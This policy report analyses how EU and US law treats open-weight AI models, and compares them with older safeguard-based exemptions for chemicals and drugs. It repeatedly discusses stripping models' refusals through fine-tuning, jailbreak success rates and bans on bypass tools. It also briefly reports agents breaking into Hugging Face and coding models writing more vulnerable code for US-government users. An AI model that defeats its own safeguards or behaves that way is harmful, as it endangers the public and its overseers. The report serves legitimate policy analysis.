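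The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could argue that removing safeguards changes a model's systemic risk significantly, however little computation it takes. This is less likely because the Commission's own FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed that figure. The modifier may also be hard to find, or may not be running a business. Under the Act, making a model available means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posts a copy without safeguards for free could fall outside the rules.

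The Commission reasons that modifications above the threshold change the risk in ways the original developer can't reasonably foresee. This suggests that it expects developers of systemic-risk models to foresee smaller modifications. Since safeguard removal is cheap, common and well known, it belongs in their risk assessments. The model rules don't require anyone to make such an assessment for a model below the systemic-risk class.

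### What the Code of Practice asks of open developers

Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for developers of systemic-risk models, though others may adopt it.

The Code has no separate, lighter set of safety requirements for developers who publish weights. Signatories must have safeguards that suit how they release the model and can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. They must also test what the model can do when realistic attackers try to get the most out of it. For a developer about to publish weights, the natural way to meet both requirements is to fine-tune a private copy to do harmful tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The Code doesn't appear to require developers to test every altered version that others publish later.

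Developers of models with systemic risk must, however, keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout each model's life. Since a company can't update weights that people have already downloaded, the assessment before publication matters much more for open models.

The Code also requires each developer to decide who inside the company is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work. This could be useful before an open release, when someone with authority can still stop it.

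If a company signs the Code, the Commission concentrates on checking whether the company follows it, and may reduce a fine because of commitments the company has carried out. Companies that don't sign must explain how they comply by other means, and can expect more requests for information. Meta, one of the best-known developers of open-weight models, declined to sign in 2025, as PPC Land reported, but it still had to meet the underlying duties.

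### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. For models put on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, require its developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

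The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal summary on Mondaq gives the date as August 29 and describes two sets of requests. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

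The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Open-source developers also have to publish these summaries, so some of them may be among those companies. The summary requirement is a good one to enforce first because officials can easily check whether a summary exists, while it is much harder to judge whether a developer has taken enough account of fine-tuning.

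As of October 2026, the procedure for fines was still in draft. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years. This would give the AI Office time to pursue slow cases, but a late fine wouldn't remove the copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

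A recall has the same weakness. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. For open-weight models, this may be its most valuable power, if it learns of a dangerous model early enough.

### The ban on systems that make sexual abuse imagery

The Omnibus relaxed parts of the Act but also added a ban that applies to open-source systems. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not supply AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

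Being capable of producing such material doesn't make a system illegal. Under the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the ban in two situations:

- It supplies a system whose intended purpose is to make the material.
- It supplies a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification", and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this and correct misuse.

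The first rule covers a company that fine-tunes an open image generator to undress people and then sells it. The rule applies regardless of how much computation the company used, so staying below the one-third threshold doesn't exempt it. The second rule covers general image tools, whose makers don't want this use but can foresee it.

The ban covers systems, so it is less clear how it applies to a developer who publishes only weights. Someone else may build the weights into a usable image generator and become the provider of that system.

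Separate rules apply to users. A business may not use any system to make the material, even by getting around good safeguards. But the Act's duties for users don't cover people acting privately, so the authorities would probably have to rely on criminal law against someone who removes a model's safeguards and makes such images at home.

### What is reasonable for a model that users can change

The preamble to the Omnibus lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A safeguard is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or sufficiently reduces its likelihood. The provider must consider foreseeable ways around the safeguard, but only those that need no significant technical modification. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026)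 concludes that a provider relying only on its terms of use would struggle to meet this standard.

The obligations of open-weight model developers depend heavily on whether fine-tuning counts as a significant technical modification. If it does, developers must guard against cleverly worded prompts but not against retraining. Otherwise, they need safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and refusal training would not qualify.

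The word "significant" could refer to effort or to effect. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples takes little effort but can transform what a model will produce. The more lenient reading, that it refers to effect, seems more likely, because legislators probably would not have listed refusal training as a suitable measure if it had to withstand retraining. That reading would make the ban much weaker against altered image generators, and the authorities would have to pursue whoever altered or supplied them.

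Even on the lenient reading, an open developer would probably need more than a separate filter that users can switch off in the settings, since switching it off would not count as a significant technical modification. Cleaning the training data looks safer for the developer, because users cannot turn that off. The standard could also rise, since safeguards must match the state of the art. If researchers found a reliable way to make image models resist fine-tuning, a developer who ignored it might no longer comply.

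The duty to correct misuse is also more flexible for open models. Legislators accept that a reasonable response depends on how the provider distributes the system, and they mention open-source releases specifically. The provider of a hosted service can block an abusive customer the same day, while the developer of an open model might fix the problem in the next version, warn businesses that use the current one, and ask hosting sites to remove altered copies.

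Like the American test for chemical mixtures, this test does not define the required effort, and European developers do not yet have an equivalent of the DEA's concentration limits. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until January 8, 2027.

### The dispute over who deserves the exemption

The best argument for the exemption is that it spares small developers costs they would struggle to pay. A university group outside Europe might be unable to afford a European representative or documentation for every company that wants to use its model. Without the exemption, the group might exclude European users. Those users would lose a model they could study and adapt, while anyone determined to misuse it could probably still get a copy elsewhere.

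Critics complain of "open-washing", in which companies get the legal and commercial benefits of calling a model open source while keeping most of its development secret. The complaint has some force, because the documentation that the Act waives would include the training process, the tests and their results, which nobody can work out from the weights. Transparency therefore justifies only part of the exemption.

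The Commission has answered some of this criticism by denying the exemptions to models with restrictive licences or disguised payments. Developers must still publish a summary of their training data, though it is much less informative than the data itself. Requiring them to release the full data and code would exclude most of today's open-weight models, including many that are useful to researchers, and would not make the models' safeguards harder to remove.

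A smaller change would require exempt developers to publish their safety test results, including any from tests after fine-tuning. This would be a small burden on developers that had already run the tests, and users and regulators would learn more about the risks than they could from the weights alone.

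## United States laws and bills on open-weight models

American legislators have mostly classified AI models by the size of the training run and the developer, not by whether the weights are public. California and New York have no lighter rules for open-weight models, and the main federal bills don't appear to create any. A company that publishes its weights would have to do much the same reporting and testing as one that keeps them private. But most of the strongest powers in the bills work only on copies the developer still controls.

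### From monitoring to SB 1047

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence that open weights added enough risk to justify restrictions. It also advised the government to keep collecting and assessing evidence, and to be ready to act if the risks grew. Its advice concerned the models of mid-2024, which were far weaker than today's.

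According to Myrow's 2024 radio report, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, California's bill SB 1047 covered only AI systems that cost more than $100 million to train and would have let the state's attorney general sue developers whose technology harmed people. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) wrote that the bill would have required developers to assess risks and adopt reasonable safeguards before release, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

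SB 1047 also addressed modified copies. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the result only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that altered copies did not cause catastrophic harm. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computation, so the original developer would have remained responsible for nearly every copy without safeguards. The EU sets a similarly high threshold for modifiers but gives the original developer a much vaguer duty to anticipate smaller changes.

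The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but only the copies they controlled. Without that limit, nobody could have complied after publishing a covered model. The duty of care would still have seriously hindered open releases, because fine-tuning can undo refusal training. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told Myrow that providers of such a general-purpose technology would struggle to know what the bill required. His objection is strongest for open-weight developers, who would have been responsible for changes that strangers made to their models.

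Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill judged models by their cost and size instead of by the risks of their use.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. It also sorts developers by size but requires much less of them. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model above that threshold, a developer must publish a report on its intended uses and any restrictions. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers generally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident.

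According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators rewrote it to follow SB 53 closely, with the same computation and revenue thresholds, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. Tam adds that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act distinguishes open from closed models. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing the weights. The framework that SB 53 requires must explain how the company secures unreleased weights, so that part no longer matters for a model once its weights are public. A small company that publishes a very large model has lighter duties because of its low revenue, and would have the same duties if it kept the model closed.

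SB 53 doesn't require a developer to show that its safeguards survive fine-tuning, and officials can't use it to veto a release. But it does require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. If a framework ignores fine-tuning, outsiders can point this out before the developer releases its next model.

### What the federal government requires now

No federal statute requires a developer to test a model or get permission before publishing its weights. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order also directs federal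 agencies to develop a classified process for assessing models.

In practice, the administration has gone further. Within weeks of the order, it put export controls on two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits.

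In October, the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release.

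A voluntary system backed by the threat of a directive can work on a company that runs its models on its own servers. The threat is much weaker against a developer that has already published its weights, or one that has not signed the accord and does not tell the government its plans.

### How the main federal proposals compare

Members of Congress have responded with several bills, none of which has passed. The table covers the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July and four newer proposals.

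| Proposal | Who is covered | Who tests | Who may block a release | Separate rule for open weights | New review after modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Licensed private evaluators, for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | No exemption | New public report after a substantial modification, which can include releasing the weights |
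| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Independent verification organisations | The government, by refusing approval | None reported | No rule reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | None reported | No rule reported |
| American AI Security Act | Developers of "covered" foundation models | National Security Agency (NSA) | The government, if the developer doesn't follow the NSA's recommendations | None reported | Yes, after a substantial modification |
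| Anthropic's draft | Very large developers | The developer and registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | None reported | No rule reported |

Representative Lori Trahan has been revising the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the version in her November 19 summary would keep state laws with stronger protections and override weaker ones. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the July bill with her, has not formally joined the new version.

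All these bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. A Republican president could still veto what they pass.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish a report when releasing it, and must tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours.

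The second tier adds a public safety framework, a yearly audit and registration. It covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months on whether the company controls its risks well enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

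The bill defines catastrophic risk partly by what people could already do without the model. Help with a biological or cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available". This resembles marginal risk, but with a useful limit. The definition excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't rely on that exclusion just because another open-weight model gives the same answer. The text still leaves some room to argue that the other model makes the help publicly available.

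The bill also leaves unclear who is legally responsible for a modified copy. It counts the computation used for a model's original training as well as any fine-tuning "the developer applies" to an earlier model. Read literally, this might make a frontier developer of a hobbyist who fine-tunes a very large open-weight model for an hour, with a report to publish and fines of up to $1 million a day. More likely, a court would count only the computation the hobbyist had used, and almost nobody who just removes refusals would qualify. Legislators should probably add a sentence to settle this.

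### An open release under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose an American company in the top tier offers a new model as a hosted service in March and publishes its weights in September.

1. In March it publishes a report on the model, including the results of its risk assessments. Its evaluator has access to the company's records and staff.
2. In September it must publish another report if the open release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, and Commerce can order an extra assessment after one.
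3. In October a stranger fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals and posts the copy. Unauthorised changes to a model's weights count as a serious incident, but an open licence normally allows changes, so the company may have nothing to report.
4. In December Commerce finds that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and issues an emergency order. The company must stop distributing and hosting the model.

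The order in December would also apply to fine-tuned copies and to later models trained substantially on the original's outputs, but it would bind only the company, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It might bind a website that distributes the weights for the company, but probably not the stranger who posted the altered copy in October or people who had already downloaded it.

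The timing in September is a bigger weakness, because the company may publish its report at the same moment as the weights. The public might then learn of an open release only when it is too late to stop. The evaluator partly remedies this, since it must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to Commerce within 72 hours of identifying one, but smaller developers have no such evaluator. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July bill lets a developer decide whether to release a seriously dangerous model. The objection slightly understates the emergency power, which can stop a release in advance, but only if Commerce knows the release is coming.

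### Approval before release

Other bills address the timing problem by having the government review a model before release. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensing is more useful for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the government can still shut down a closed model's hosted service after release. Licensing open-weight models is also more open to challenge as a prior restraint on speech.

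The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the NSA 30 days to examine a model before release, and up to 30 more if needed. MeriTalk reports that the review would cover serious cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. A substantially modified model would need another review before release.

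That last rule could apply to a company that had passed review with a hosted model and then wanted to publish the weights, if Commerce's regulations treated the change as substantial. But if the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from slow officials, and a late answer does only modest harm when the model is closed. For an open-weight model, a missed deadline could allow a dangerous release that can't be undone. Legislators could reasonably give the NSA more time to review open releases, though the longer wait would also burden developers whose models turned out to be harmless.

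The SAFE AI Act draft, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three bills they compare. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

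The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This could matter more to open-weight developers than the testing. If an altered copy of a model breaks into a company's network, the victim may never find the person who altered it and will seek compensation from the original developer. Making the developer pay would discourage open releases of capable models, as SB 1047 might have done, but exempting the developer whenever someone had changed the weights would often leave victims with nobody to sue. The draft's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months.

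### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill in the autumn. A summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), links the draft to a framework Anthropic published in June. The framework covered only developers that build very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

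Developers would test their models and publish safety plans, and outside evaluators registered with Commerce would review them regularly. The government could block a model only if it might soon cause over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

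Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is now. The requirement to go to court gives developers better protection against a vague order like the June directive. This requirement works fairly well for closed models, because a judge can stop a service that is already running. With an open release, Commerce would have to learn of the danger, prepare its case and win an order before the company uploaded the file. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since outlined stricter legislation.

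### Shutdown duties and tools that remove safeguards

An earlier bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, explicitly counted open-source release as deployment, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would have banned developers from deploying a covered model unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme.

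The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, might unintentionally create lighter rules for open-weight models. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast, a system offered to others would be covered only if it cost more than $100 million in computing to train and its operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that gave away a model's weights might never earn that much from the model, and would then be exempt from the shutdown requirement, which it could not meet for downloaded copies anyway.

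Senator Mark Warner's proposal, confusingly also called the SAFE AI Act, would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The ban could apply to people who publish such tools in the United States, even if a foreign company made the model.

The effect of a ban on tools meant to remove safeguards would depend largely on how the law defines "meant". Software for fine-tuning a model on legal contracts can also remove its refusals, and banning all such software would end most legitimate work on open-weight models. A ban limited to tools whose main purpose is removing safeguards would be easier to justify, but people could get around it with ordinary fine-tuning software and a small set of harmful examples.

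Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been discussing another bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that it would give developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe releases. The senators had not published a text. Such a duty would raise the question, as SB 1047 did, of how much care developers of open-weight models must take over copies that other people change.

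### Models published abroad

Most of these proposals would have little effect on a model that a Chinese company publishes on the internet, and many may not cover it. ChinaTalk reported in October that no released Chinese model was thought to have used 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. A model can therefore come close to the American frontier and still fall below the threshold for American legal duties.

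Chinese developers will probably pass that threshold eventually. The FRONTIER Act covers companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", so on paper it could then apply to them. The Commerce Department could fine a company with American offices or customers, and an emergency order might bind an American partner that helped distribute the model. The department could do much less against a company with no assets in the United States. The Act also has no equivalent of the importer in European product law, who is legally responsible for a foreign manufacturer's goods.

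The approval bills have a similar problem. A Chinese company is unlikely to let the NSA examine an unreleased model or accept American government evaluators in its offices. If it published the weights without approval, Americans could download them within minutes. A court order under Anthropic's draft would have the same problem. These bills can still delay the spread of abilities that American companies develop first, but probably only until a foreign open-weight model matches them.

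Congress has more power over American users than over foreign developers. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Nick LaLota introduced in October, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. MeriTalk reports that it would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on those models. Agencies could enforce the purchasing ban through their own procurement rules, wherever the developer is based.

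The ban would protect the government from unreliable models but would not protect the public from people who misuse them. There is some evidence for the concern about reliability. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites a June 2026 test by the consultancy Booz Allen, in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. The institute, a think tank that favours free markets, acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. Agencies may struggle to apply a ban based on a model's origin, since some of the largest American open releases this year were built on Chinese models.

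### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

The Manhattan Institute would rather give people an American alternative. AI companies have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against security threats without being accused of acting as a cartel. The institute proposes granting it only to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

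Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 percent for American ones. The institute argues that businesses choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are irregular, so they cannot plan around them. A release schedule would help businesses plan. Price also matters, and regular releases would let more hosting companies compete to offer American models cheaply.

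The institute presents American models as the safer choice. It cites a 2025 federal evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. That result is a good reason for a bank to prefer an American model for its customer service, but it is weak evidence about deliberate misuse, because someone who downloads either kind of model can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it.

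The proposal therefore depends on what the independent evaluation measures. Evaluators would need to test each model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and be free to fail it even if the company had promised to release it that month. The institute accepts that a suitable model must be strong enough to compete with Chinese models and still safe enough to publish, and that the range of capability that meets both conditions may be narrow.

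American releases wouldn't remove Chinese models from the internet, so a person planning an attack could still choose whichever model was most useful. The releases would more likely help ordinary users, and sometimes defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack. Its staff finished the work with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own servers.

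## What the cases share and where AI differs

People were removing safeguards from products with lighter legal duties long before AI models could be downloaded. The table compares the main cases. Crush-resistant opioids and Wi-Fi routers were not given lighter duties, but they show what happened when makers had to rely on a built-in safeguard.

| Case | What earns the lighter tier | Who could remove the safeguard | What regulators did when it failed | Who carries the remaining duties |
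|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diphenoxylate with atropine | A small opioid dose and an ingredient that makes overuse unpleasant | Someone able to separate the two drugs | No clear failure so far | Registered firms, prescribers, pharmacies |
| Hydrocodone combinations | A dose limit and a second medicine | Nobody had to, because people misused the tablets as sold | Moved them to Schedule II in 2014 | Registered firms, prescribers, pharmacies |
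| Crush-resistant opioids | No lighter tier, only a label | Users who found other ways to take the drug | Asked Endo to withdraw Opana ER | Registered firms, prescribers, pharmacies |
| Denatured alcohol | Additives that taste bad and are hard to separate | Bootleggers' chemists | Changed the additives and tightened permits | Distillers, permit holders, anyone who recovers the alcohol |
| Exempt chemical mixtures | A formula that resists illegal use and recovery | Drug traffickers | Narrowed the general exemption, then ended the one for ephedrine | Registered suppliers |
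| Conversion-resistant cold medicine | None, because the DEA refused an exemption | Methamphetamine makers | Kept the ordinary sales rules | Shops |
| Explosives precursors (EU) | Low concentration | A buyer who concentrates the chemical | Ended the looser registration option | Sellers, and the buyer |
| Published encryption | Publication | No safeguard to remove | Tier unaffected | Sellers of closed products |
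| Open-source software (EU) | No commercial supply | Anyone who edits the code | Tier unaffected | Firms that build the code into products, and to a small extent stewards |
| Wi-Fi routers | No lighter tier | Owners who change the settings or firmware | Fined TP-Link over a setting it had supplied | Router makers |
| Open-weight models (EU) | An open licence, publication and no charge, outside the systemic-risk class | Anyone who fine-tunes the model | Tier unaffected | Developers for copyright and training summaries, and firms that build the model into regulated systems |

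### How regulators test a safeguard and withdraw a tier

When lighter rules depend on a safeguard, regulators usually ask how hard the safeguard is to defeat. The Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau moved two alcohol formulas to its lighter class because the additives would be very difficult to separate from the alcohol. The exception for hydrocodone had no such test. A tablet qualified if its second ingredient worked as a medicine, whether or not that ingredient deterred misuse, and the DEA did not end the exception until 2014.

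The DEA acted faster on ephedrine, which people use to make methamphetamine. According to the Federal Register's *Elimination of Exemptions for Chemical Mixtures* (2008), the agency exempted mixtures containing up to 5 percent ephedrine or pseudoephedrine in 2003, mainly to spare makers of dietary supplements. The FDA banned the sale of ephedrine supplements the next year, which should have made legal demand collapse, but the DEA received more and more requests to import the exempt mixtures. Some of these mixtures had already turned up in illegal drug laboratories. The DEA ended the exemption in August 2007.

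This is roughly how a conditional exemption should work. But the DEA relied on import requests for its warning, and nobody has to file a request before downloading a model.

Where a lighter tier depends on publication or the absence of a sale, removing a safeguard makes no legal difference. A volunteer's software library stays outside the Cyber Resilience Act after someone removes its security features, and an open-weight model keeps its EU exemptions after users remove its refusals. These tiers are more stable than the ones for chemicals, but only because legislators never made safety a condition of entry. Legislators therefore have to address danger through separate rules, as the EU does with its systemic-risk class.

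### Who takes over the duties

Legislators usually assign the remaining duties to firms that officials can find. European manufacturers must check the free code they build into their products. After the ephedrine exemption ended, anyone who made, distributed, imported or exported the mixtures had to register with the DEA, keep records of larger transactions for two years, and report suspicious orders.

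This arrangement works when a product has to pass through a firm before it can do much harm. Chemicals usually do, but a model that someone runs on their own computer may not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose. A few of the older laws put a duty on the person who makes the change, such as a European who concentrates a weak chemical at home, but officials still have to find that person.

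Tighter rules also tend to push people towards whatever remains easy to get. DEA's *Exemption of Chemical Mixtures* (1998) describes how methamphetamine makers repeatedly changed their main ingredient. The agency restricted one such ingredient in 1980, and by the middle of the decade most makers had moved to ephedrine powder. Congress regulated the powder in 1988, so makers bought ephedrine tablets over the counter. When Congress regulated those too, they switched to pseudoephedrine and to tablets that combined ephedrine with other drugs, which Congress regulated in 1996. The DEA still took part in more than 1,400 seizures of methamphetamine laboratories in 1997.

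### Why one successful remover can be enough

The biggest difference between AI models and the physical products is that a person who removes a model's safeguards can give the modified model to everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a product, and each has a 2 percent chance of removing its safeguard.

If the product is a chemical mixture, about 20 people succeed (1,000 × 0.02). The other 980 have a mixture they can't use.

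If the product is an open-weight model, the number that matters is the chance that at least one person succeeds:

1 − 0.98^1000 ≈ 0.999999998

The chance that all 1,000 fail is about 2 in a billion. Whoever succeeds can post the altered model, and the others can download it.

A somewhat better safeguard is therefore worth much less for a model than for a chemical:

| Each person's chance of removing the safeguard | Chemical: average number who succeed | Model: chance that at least one succeeds |
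|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |

Halving each person's chance of removing the safeguard, from 2 to 1 percent, prevents half of the chemical misuse but barely changes the chance that someone produces an altered copy of the model. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the developer would need a safeguard that each person had only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of removing.

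The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which isn't quite realistic. If removing a safeguard required a technique that nobody had discovered yet, all 1,000 people would probably fail, and the formula would greatly overstate the risk until somebody found it.

The example also assumes that people who alter a model will share it freely. This seems reasonable for models that are cheap to alter, since people have already published thousands of text models with disabled safeguards. But a criminal group might keep an altered model to itself or sell access to it.

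Not everyone who downloads an altered model can use it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, so well-resourced groups will probably pose most of the risk from them. But the framework also describes a division of labour much like the one in the example, in which a professional team removes the safeguards and releases the result, and ordinary users run it without modifying it.

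Companies that sell films, music and software faced this problem decades ago. In *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*, an essay from around 2000, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that almost any copy protection stops an average user but none stops a skilled one. The skilled user can then write a simple tool that lets everyone else get past it. The technology blog Freedom to Tinker calls this the "break once, infringe anywhere" model. Schneier's examples include a Stephen King e-book that appeared in unprotected copies two days after its release.

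Users can remove safeguards from closed models too. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, through hosted fine-tuning, and argues that restricting open weights doesn't fix this weakness. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats closed models as safe. But a customer who alters a closed model doesn't get a file to pass on, so 1,000 misusers would each have to repeat the work where the provider can see it. The customer can share the method, but the provider can then block it.

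### Five other differences

**Nobody can recall released model weights.** When the DEA moved hydrocodone combinations to Schedule II, the new duties covered existing stock as well as new production. A regulator that withdrew a lighter tier for open-weight models could change the duties for future releases but could not retrieve copies already downloaded. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by risk and advises developers to suspend the release of red ones. If a model turns out to be red after release, the framework can only recommend that others in the wider ecosystem respond.

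**An AI model has no physical supply to limit.** A methamphetamine maker needs more ephedrine for every batch, and since 2006 Congress has required the DEA to limit its production and imports to legitimate needs. A user needs to download a model only once. Limits on computer chips are a weak substitute, since a user may need only one chip.

**Models cross borders without an importer.** The 1988 United Nations convention gave many countries a similar test for chemical mixtures, and foreign chemicals generally arrive through a port and a registered company. Governments have no comparable shared test for model weights. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models are often modified several times in different countries, which makes it harder to work out who caused a harm.

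**Capability grows with each generation.** Ethanol is no stronger than it was in 1906, so a good rule for denaturing it can last for decades. A rule for open-weight models may soon apply to models much more powerful than those it was written for. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) estimates that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten in tests from 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that by August 2025 the best models were within five percentage points of human experts' estimated score on a test of practical biology. Even a model downloaded years ago can become more capable, because users find better ways to fine-tune it or get it to reason.

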